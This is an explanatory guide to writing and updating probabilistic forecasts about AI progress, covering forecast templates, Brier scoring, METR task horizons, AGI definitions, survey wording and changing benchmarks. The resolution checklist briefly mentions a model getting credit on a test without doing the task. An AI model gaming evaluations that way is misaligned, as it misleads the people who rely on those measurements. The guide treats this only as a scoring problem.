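# How to specify and update probabilistic forecasts about AI

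## The parts of a complete forecast

A probabilistic forecast is a claim about the future with a number for how likely it is to come true, such as "70% chance of rain." Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern when AI systems will gain some ability or how well they will do on some test. The forecasters include researchers, AI company employees, and amateurs on Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from the public and scores them later. Specifying a forecast means stating it fully enough that someone else can check it, and updating it means changing the number as evidence comes in. Both are harder for AI than for rain because people disagree about which events matter and the tests of progress keep changing.

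### What a reader cannot tell from "AGI by 2027"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine that can learn and reason as people do, but it has no agreed definition. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may later decide that AGI arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, noted that a near-perfect score on its puzzles doesn't prove that a model is AGI. So someone who reads "AGI by 2027" in late 2026 can't tell whether the forecaster means a future event or one that Brockman thinks may already have happened.

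The date is also unclear. "By 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027 or by the end of 31 December 2027. For someone writing at the end of November 2026, the first reading leaves about one month and the second leaves thirteen. The phrase also gives no probability. Someone may use it because they think AGI is nearly certain by then, or because they give it a one-in-five chance and find that alarming enough.

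Professional forecasters can sound just as vague in a short quotation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". (An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The quotation contains neither a probability nor a definition, though his group had just published a longer update of its forecasts, so the vagueness may be due to the excerpting. The same article quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. This forecast includes a period, but one reader will take "reasonable" to mean 10% and another 40%.

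In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi complained that people who compare their dates for AI are often dating different milestones. He distinguished an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every digital task, and put the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Readers can disagree with this forecast because it has a defined milestone and a probability, which "AGI by 2027" lacks.

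### A template

A complete forecast has seven parts.

| Part | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What event or quantity is the forecast about? | People argue over a word while meaning different things by it |
| Resolution criteria | Who decides the outcome, and by what written rules? | After the fact, both sides claim to have been right |
| Probability or range | How likely is the event, or where will the quantity probably fall? | "It could happen" fits every outcome |
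| Deadline | By what date must the event happen, or on what date does someone read off the quantity? | A failed forecast becomes one that has not come true yet |
| Information date | What is the last date from which the forecaster used evidence? | Readers blame the forecaster for missing news that came later, or give credit for foresight that was only news |
| Conditions | What must hold for the forecast to apply? | The forecaster can excuse any miss with an assumption nobody had heard of |
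| Update history | What were the earlier numbers, and when and why did they change? | Nobody can tell a settled view from one that the forecaster adopted last week |

The resolver is the person, panel or program that applies the resolution criteria. Sometimes the resolver finds that the criteria do not fit what happened and closes the question without an outcome. This is called an annulment.

The last three parts are the easiest to leave out, and the events of November 2026 show why they matter. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, but many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier anyway. A forecast labelled "November 2026" might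 come from before or after that report, and readers can't tell which without an information date. thezvi thought many of these revisions were months overdue, since the AI companies had already been describing their own speed in public. Readers can check whether he is right about a given forecaster only if an update history records what that forecaster believed in, say, June.

His own post also contains a conditional forecast. He wrote that he would be surprised to see nothing close to a fully automated AI researcher by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". If governments or the companies do limit the pace, the forecast no longer applies, and the absence of anything close to such a researcher by then would not count against him.

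### The clairvoyance test

A quick way to test whether a target and its criteria are clear enough is to imagine giving the question to a clairvoyant, someone who can see everything that will happen. The question passes if the clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event occurred, without having to ask what you meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit this test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of forecasting.

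One of the failing examples in the guidelines is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant could watch every AI system for a century and still not know how to tell the two kinds of goal apart. "AGI by 2027" fails in the same way, as current results already show. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with one test harness (the software, tools and limits with which a tester runs a model) and 62.7% with a neutral one. Both scores are public, yet people still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. More test scores would not settle the question, because people disagree about what "AGI" means.

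Metaculus suggests replacing a question that fails with several that pass. "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes questions such as whether the country loses first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar remains the leading reserve currency. The drawback is that none of these is what the person originally wanted to know.

Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which are clearly worded but miss what the person asking cares about. His example of an ambiguous question is a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. As the date approached, nobody was sure what "regularly" or "restaurant" covered. The two bettors needed an arbiter, and even the arbiter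 wasn't sure the decision was correct.

The misaligned case concerns a North Korean missile. Traders on the betting site Tradesports could buy a contract on whether North Korea would launch one by a certain date, and the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile. The Department declined to confirm it, citing national security, and so the contract resolved as "no". A clairvoyant would have had no trouble with that contract, which is why passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. (Gil does not think the rule was foolish. The Department's statements had looked like a good guide to launches.)

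### Calibration and the Brier score

Even when a question is perfectly clear, a single outcome usually can't show whether the probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, that doesn't prove her wrong, because she also gave a 30% chance to it not happening. But we can check many of her forecasts together for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gave 70% to each of twenty events and fourteen happened, she was well calibrated at that level. If only eight happened, she was overconfident.

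A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose ten of twenty questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which are more likely to turn out "yes". Another gives 90% to ten of the questions, nine of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, one of which does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. A score that distinguishes the two has to depend on how close each probability was to the outcome.

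The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. In the twenty-question example, the forecaster who always answered 50% averages 0.25 and the other averages 0.09.

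The reason for squaring is that forecasters respond to the way people score them. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance and wonders what number to report. Her expected score, by her own lights, is the score in each case weighted by 70% and 30%:

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
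| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

She does best by reporting what she believes. This holds for any belief. If *p* is the probability she believes and *q* the one she reports, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on her report. The term before it penalizes the distance between her report and her belief, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

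Some scoring rules look sensible but don't reward honest probabilities. If the same forecaster is scored by the plain distance between probability and outcome, without squaring, her honest 70% has an expected score of 0.42, while a report of 100% has 0.30. Since lower is better, she would do best to claim a certainty she does not feel. Gil lists rewards that draw forecasters away from their true probabilities among the known faults of forecasting platforms. Gil also lists a fault that no scoring formula can fix. On a question about human extinction, a forecaster who cares about the reward has reason to assume survival, because she can collect it only if she is alive. Forecasts of dates and quantities need different scoring rules, based on the same principle.

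### The 32-hour question

The 50% task horizon, a measure of AI ability, seems at first to avoid most of the trouble with "AGI". METR researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To measure it, researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, run an AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

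METR's own term is "time horizon", which is easily misread. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said that people have often misinterpreted METR's chart. The figure measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, but it is commonly misread as how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Forecasters also use "horizon" in an unrelated sense, for the time between making a forecast and its deadline. A forecast made on 1 December 2026 with a deadline of 1 June 2027 has a forecast horizon of six months.

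Some forecasts about the task horizon are close to complete. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% task horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. (A percentile is the value below which the forecaster puts that percentage of the probability.) The best model she had a figure for was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Doubling at the 2019 to 2025 pace would have brought that to a little under 20 hours by December, and she went somewhat higher because there were signs of a faster recent trend. On 5 March she publicly revisited the forecast because the next Claude model had measured about 12 hours, and she called her January numbers much too conservative.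 Readers can see what she believed, what evidence she used, and what changed her mind. The forecast's main weakness is the measurement it relies on. METR's 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between her 20th and 80th percentiles.

An informal question such as "Will AI reach a 32-hour horizon by mid-2027?" has a number and an approximate date, so it seems much better than "AGI by 2027", but it still leaves a lot open, including whether the answer is already yes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A work week is 40 hours, which is more than 32, but "about a work week" is a journalist's second-hand paraphrase. A resolver would want METR's own estimate and its error bars,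 and would look for them in the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

On other tasks the answer is no. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% mark on that work is therefore far below 32 hours. A stricter success rate lowers the figure further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% mark on real work at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the models' favour. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slower than its regular staff. Naam grants this but argues that the gap is too wide for this to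 explain all of it. A forecaster who does not know which tasks and success rate the question is about could be off by a factor of a hundred from that alone.

The remaining gaps are smaller, but any of them could decide the outcome:

- Does "AI" include models that a company has built and not released? METR does not measure even every public one: in its list of recent models without a figure are GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.
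- Is the question about what models can do, or about what METR publishes? Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has a default for such cases, which is to go by the true answer unless the author stresses the source, but a question that someone asks over lunch has no default.
- Which day is "mid-2027", and must the model's release, METR's test or the publication of the result fall before it? METR warns that the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be long.
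- How sure does the measurement have to be? In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and 32 is twice that. The November update brought in longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates.
- Which edition of the test counts? When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the figures for the same models moved somewhat.
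- What happens if METR publishes 33 hours in June and corrects it to 29 in August? In March 2026 it had to correct a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its published figures.

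## Choosing the event or quantity to forecast

An author could specify every detail of the 32-hour question and still have chosen the wrong question. People mostly care about METR's task horizon as a proxy for whether AI systems can take over long pieces of skilled work. Most targets in AI forecasting are proxies, because the events that matter most, such as AI taking over AI research, don't happen on an identifiable day.

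A good stand-in nearly always happens if the important event does, and rarely happens otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be doing most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2028, and picks a benchmark score (a result on a fixed set of test problems) as her stand-in. If AI is doing most of the research by then, she thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has reached the score. If not, a model might have reached it anyway, with a 20% chance. Her probability for the score should then be

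0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

A reader who takes her 41% as a forecast of automated research will overestimate her probability of it by 11 percentage points. If a model does reach the score, the chance that AI is doing most of the research, which is the event she cared about, is still only 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66%.

### What the usual measures show

| Measure | What it shows | How it can rise without the change it stands for |
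|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How many problems in a fixed set a model solves | The problems leak into the training data, or developers tune the model to the test |
| Task horizon | How long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate | The test tasks are tidier than real jobs |
| Capability index | A model's overall standing across many benchmarks | Large gains on a few kinds of test lift the index while other abilities stand still |
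| Revenue or adoption | What customers pay, or how many people use AI | Prices go up, or people use AI for trivial chores |
| Research automation | How much of an AI company's research its own systems do, or how much they speed it up | Staff overestimate the time they save, or the AI does the easy tasks while the hard ones hold up the work |
| Expert judgement | Whether informed people think AI has passed a threshold | Opinion shifts, or different people join the panel |

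Benchmark scores are the easiest quantities to check, but they also stop being informative the fastest. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the score no longer separates them. A benchmark target three years away may therefore be trivial long before its deadline.

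Task horizons have more room to rise, but they can rise faster than forecasters expect. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked them to predict the longest 80% task horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from a longest horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the experts expected over eight months had come in under three weeks.

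A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, which makes it harder to distort with a single test, but its points may not keep the same meaning over time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) draw on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale from the research group Epoch AI. They infer that each extra point has recently brought a larger gain in the speed of software research than before. Someone could therefore forecast the index correctly for 2027 and still be badly wrong about AI's effects.

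Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how society changes as a result. Adoption belongs to the second stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. That figure is hard to interpret because "assist" covers both a lawyer who has an AI draft a contract and one who has it check the spelling. A low figure would also be hard to interpret, since offices can take years to adopt something that already works.

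Measures of research automation are closest to what worries many forecasters, and most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes, among other metrics, asking researchers how much AI tools speed them up on each kind of task and how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Such surveys are easy to run, but they record what staff believe about their own speed. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate such figures and warn that they may be too high. They also point out that making employees 1.7 times as productive is a much smaller change than making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Research also has to wait for computers and experiments, and faster staff do little to shorten that wait. A forecast of "a 1.7-fold speed-up" would therefore have to state whether it refers to employee productivity or AI progress.

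The same post gives METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, along with a warning that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. With uncertainty that wide, a question with its threshold at "twice as fast" could resolve either way.

Experts can judge outcomes that no test measures, but the forecast is then about what the experts will say. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported 23% as the probability that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panelists would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ widely, since someone who is certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose a scenario gives zero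 probability to a majority choosing it.

### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. It words the question in two ways, and the answers differ by decades.

In the surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines working without human help can do "every task" better than people can, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can carry out each occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

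| Responses from | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's account of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

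Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it more than half a century later. Data processing doesn't explain this gap, because it also appears in the raw answers from the 2023 survey, which *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates. Among respondents asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

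Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the logic suggests. The questions also came in different company. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who got the other version first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. It would be surprising if thinking about the most stubborn job in the world did not push their dates back. Still, the surveys never varied these features one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The authors of the fourth survey are also unsure, according to Portfolio, and mention the definitions and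 the wording as partial causes. (Whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities shifts the dates too.)

Adamczewski thinks the HLMI and full automation questions are close enough to pool. Weighting them equally, and making some other changes to the analysis, he gets a combined median of 2073. His practical argument is that readers will remember one number however the results are presented, and that this number has nearly always been the earlier one. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only full automation. Pooling makes it harder to cite only the earlier date. But if respondents really did have two different things in mind, 2073 is not an estimate of the date of either.

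Even specialists misread these definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. They say that language models wrote most of the report's first draft and that people then checked it. Anyone who relied on their explanation would wrongly conclude that the 69-year gap measures how slowly businesses adopt technology.

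### Five milestones side by side

Forecasts of "AGI" and of similar milestones differ just as much in what they require.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | How anyone would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | A single system passes tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy, including a conversation test and the video game Montezuma's Revenge | A demonstration, or a credible statement by the developers |
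| Metaculus: "general AI" | A single system passes harder tests, including robotics and a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | More than half of the institute's panel agrees |
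| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder | AI does the coding at an AI company without human programmers | A judgement about work inside the company |
| AI Futures Project: Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI | A judgement about what the company would prefer |

Disputes over Metaculus' question *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* are decided by majority vote among the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. The conversation tests are Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. The criteria for "general AI" that the betting site Manifold copied into its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* allow the judges to send images and audio as well as text.

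In February 2025 the median dates on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* were October 2027 for the weak version and July 2032 for the general one. By late July 2026 Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if it does, expects this in 2050. That is about 18 years after Metaculus' general AI, although the institute leaves out physical work and Metaculus includes robotics. The later date must come from something else, perhaps the demand for *every* mainly non-physical occupation, or simply from different forecasters. (A footnote in the institute's post gives a different bar, "the top human performance", which is well above the 90th percentile. Definitions can drift even within one page.)

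Lifland and colleagues all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone requires no skill at law or accounting, so it could arrive long before AGI. But they also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, so differing definitions can't explain why the institute's median is 2050. Part of the gap may exist because the institute's survey closed six months before their post, ahead of the METR report that changed their forecasts most, but the rest looks like real disagreement about what will happen.

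### How checkable targets go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, in the AI Forecasting Dictionary, an online guide for people who write forecasting questions, lists common faults in such questions. Several of the examples come from actual attempts to forecast AI.

A term is ambiguous if people understand it differently. For example, one question was about a superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds "using no hardcoded knowledge", and it is unclear whether a program with the physics of a flying object built in would count.

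A question is underspecified if its rules fail to cover something that may happen, even if every word is clear. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people. The rules don't cover an article that finds the software does better in human resources meetings and worse almost everywhere else.

A forecasting question resolves spuriously when an event meets its written criteria but isn't the kind of event the question was meant to cover. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could have resolved "yes" if the US government had taken over Ford for reasons related to car manufacturing, because Ford has a self-driving research division. Some people expect Metaculus' question on general AI to resolve spuriously too. Traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76%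 chance that the market's author would decline to call the system that met the Metaculus criteria AGI, though there were so few traders that this number is weak evidence.

A question has a trivial pathway when its outcome depends mostly on something unrelated to the change of interest. Few people entered the yearly Angry Birds competition, so a forecast about it was in effect a forecast of whether anyone with money and skill would enter. Metaculus' weak AGI question probably has this fault. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet against it cited Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. AI companies have little reason to teach their best model to play Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984. The median forecast for weak AGI also moved ten months later between February 2025 and July 2026, a period of very fast progress. One explanation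 is that forecasters are waiting for somebody to run an odd collection of tests on a single system.

The last fault is a badly chosen threshold. The Dictionary's example is the date when machines could do 100% of jobs about as well as the median employee, at less than 10,000 times the cost. Changing 100% to 99.999% might move the answer by many years, because an obscure job ("underwater basket weaving") could be hard to automate for reasons of no wider interest. AI Impacts' phrases "every task" and "all occupations" carry the same risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 90% of tasks avoids it within each occupation, but a single hard-to-automate occupation could still delay the milestone. A threshold can also be so extreme that the answer is obvious, as in asking whether the world would spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2020.

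### Several questions for one concept

One remedy is to cover a broad concept with several narrow questions that have different weaknesses. For "AI has taken over AI research", a set might ask whether, by a given date:

- METR reports an 80% task horizon of at least 40 hours;
- most researchers in a leading company's staff survey say that AI could replace a newly hired junior colleague;
- a leading company reports that AI does more than half of its research;
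- outside evaluators estimate that AI has at least doubled the speed of progress at such a company.

The horizon could be misleading because test tasks differ from research, the survey because staff may be too optimistic, and the company's report because of how the company counts. All three are less likely to be misleading at once. Sarma and colleagues recommend using several indicators together in this way, and suggest that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

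Agreement between indicators is weaker evidence when they share a source. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Extrapolating research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated give late 2027, and self-reported gains in productivity give mid-2028. These dates fall within about a year of each other, but the last two rely on what companies or their staff report about themselves. If insiders tend to exaggerate, both of those dates will be too early.

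Separate forecasts for a set of questions also don't show how likely the outcomes are to occur together. If each of the four questions above has a 50% chance of resolving yes, the chance that all four do is about 6% if they are independent and 50% if they always resolve the same way. A forecaster who wants to use the set to assess the broad concept should add a question about the combination, such as whether at least three of the four will resolve yes. The set will still miss any development that nobody thought to include.

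### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

Some people argue against forecasting AGI at all, because AI systems improve unevenly and so will never pass from narrow to general on a particular day. Sarma and colleagues call AGI "a family of related concepts" with no single threshold. An October 2026 poll gives this view some support. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is too small to rely on the exact percentages, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed even when given a definition.

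Forecasters can track capabilities separately instead of using a single term that covers them all. This is clearly better for many purposes. A government worried about cyberattacks needs forecasts of hacking ability, and it doesn't matter whether the same system can write a good novel. But separate tracking loses information when the combination of capabilities matters. For example, people care about the Superhuman AI Researcher because, once it exists, AI development could continue at full speed without human researchers. AI that was excellent at nine-tenths of the job might not have that effect.

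Vagueness also matters more when the forecaster expects the event soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, assuming that AGI comes before 2100, puts the 25th percentile at 2039 and the 75th at 2065. Three years of argument over whether AGI had arrived would add little to that 26-year spread. But if a forecaster expects a milestone within the next year or so, the same argument would last longer than the expected wait. The objection is therefore strongest against near-term forecasts, which currently get the most attention.

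### The target in the 32-hour question

For the 32-hour question, the event to forecast is METR reporting a 50% task horizon of at least 32 hours for any AI model. Requiring a report from METR fills one of the gaps in the informal version, because a model's untested ability does not count. The threshold equals four eight-hour working days, which is long enough to represent a substantial assignment.

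This choice makes the forecast depend partly on which models METR tests and how fast it publishes, so the question could resolve for reasons that have little to do with ability. A forecaster who mainly cares about ability should give a separate probability that some model could reach 32 hours on METR's tasks. That probability should be at least a little higher than the first, unless she expects METR's measurements to be too high.

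Succeeding half the time is also well short of dependable, and most of METR's tasks involve software, so two companion questions would help. The first, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, is when a model will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The second is whether OpenAI's agents will succeed at more than half of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, up from 35% in October. If METR reports a 32-hour horizon while results on both of these lag, much of the change that the longer horizon was meant to indicate will not have happened.

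## Writing resolution criteria when the test itself changes

At the end of 2025, METR's figure for GPT-5's 50% task horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes. In January 2026 it rose to 3 hours 34 minutes after METR revised its set of tasks and ran GPT-5 again, although OpenAI had not improved the model. A bet on whether GPT-5 had a three-hour horizon would have resolved "no" in late December and "yes" in February.

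Tests of AI change so often that question writers should plan for it. This checklist covers the choices to make before anyone forecasts.

| Choice | What the author has to settle |
|---|---|
| Source | Whose published figure decides the outcome, and where it has to appear |
| Test version | One named version of the test, or whichever is current |
| Test harness and spending limit | What tools and how much computing the model may use |
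| Tester | Whether a company's own result for its model counts |
| Cheating | How to score a run in which the model got credit without doing the task |
| Models covered | Released models only, or internal ones too |
| Threshold and rounding | Best estimate or error bars, and what to do with 31.9 |
| Date that counts | The model's release, the measurement or the publication |
| Fallback source | Where the resolver looks if the main source disappears |
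| Annulment | Which events close the question without an outcome |
| Later edits | What the author may still change once people have forecast |

### Source and version

Naming METR as the source isn't enough to identify a figure, because METR publishes task horizons in several places. It gave its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate post, and in mid-August the update log on its tracker page still ended with an entry from 8 May. Anyone who checked only that log would have missed the Sol estimates. The tracker also offers figures from two versions of the test, and its FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which comes from the old version.

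Outsiders can also calculate horizons because METR publishes its data. Fithian (2026) did this for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian found that this assumption fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. His more flexible curve better predicted results that he had not used to fit it.

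METR estimates how long a task takes humans by averaging the times of the people who finished it, ignoring those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took the failures into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, enough to turn a METR estimate of 25 hours into 32 or more. Both of these analysts may have improved on METR's method. But Metaculus resolves questions by the true answer by default, so a question writer who wants METR's own figure to decide the outcome has to say so in the resolution criteria.

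The next choice is which version of the test to use. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4, but rose 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5. METR considers the new set better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is reasonable for a research group but awkward for someone with a forecast about the old quantity.

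In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. The hardest level had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected version. A question about whether a model would solve 45 of them could no longer resolve "yes". A question with a 90% threshold still could, but it would be about a different set of problems.

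A question writer can name one version of the test or use whichever version is current. Naming one keeps the question's meaning fixed, but the tester may stop using that version. When METR changed versions, it re-ran only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available. A fixed version would be a particularly bad choice for the 32-hour question, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1.

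Following the current version avoids this, but the forecaster then has to predict METR's choice of tasks as well as AI progress. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added longer tasks and open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If METR counts more work of this kind towards the main figure, the same model could have a shorter horizon than before.

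### Converting a threshold from one version to another

An author might hope to convert an old threshold to the new version, as one converts miles to kilometres. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated what the conversion would look like for METR's test. He took seven models that have a horizon on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms:

log₂(new horizon) = *α* + *β* log₂(old horizon).

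An increase of 1 in a base-2 logarithm is a doubling. Costa estimates the slope *β* at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so when a horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. If the slope were exactly 1, a single factor would convert any threshold from the old version to the new one.

Suppose the two versions agree at four hours, and a forecaster set a threshold of 32 hours, eight times as long, with the old version in mind. The equivalent on the new version is 8^1.206, or about 12.3, times four hours, which comes to 49 hours. If the resolver applies "32 hours" to the new version, the threshold becomes much easier to reach, because a model needs only the equivalent of about 22 hours on the old one. A forecaster who gave a low probability because 32 hours seemed far off may lose solely because the test changed, even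 though the criteria are worded the same.

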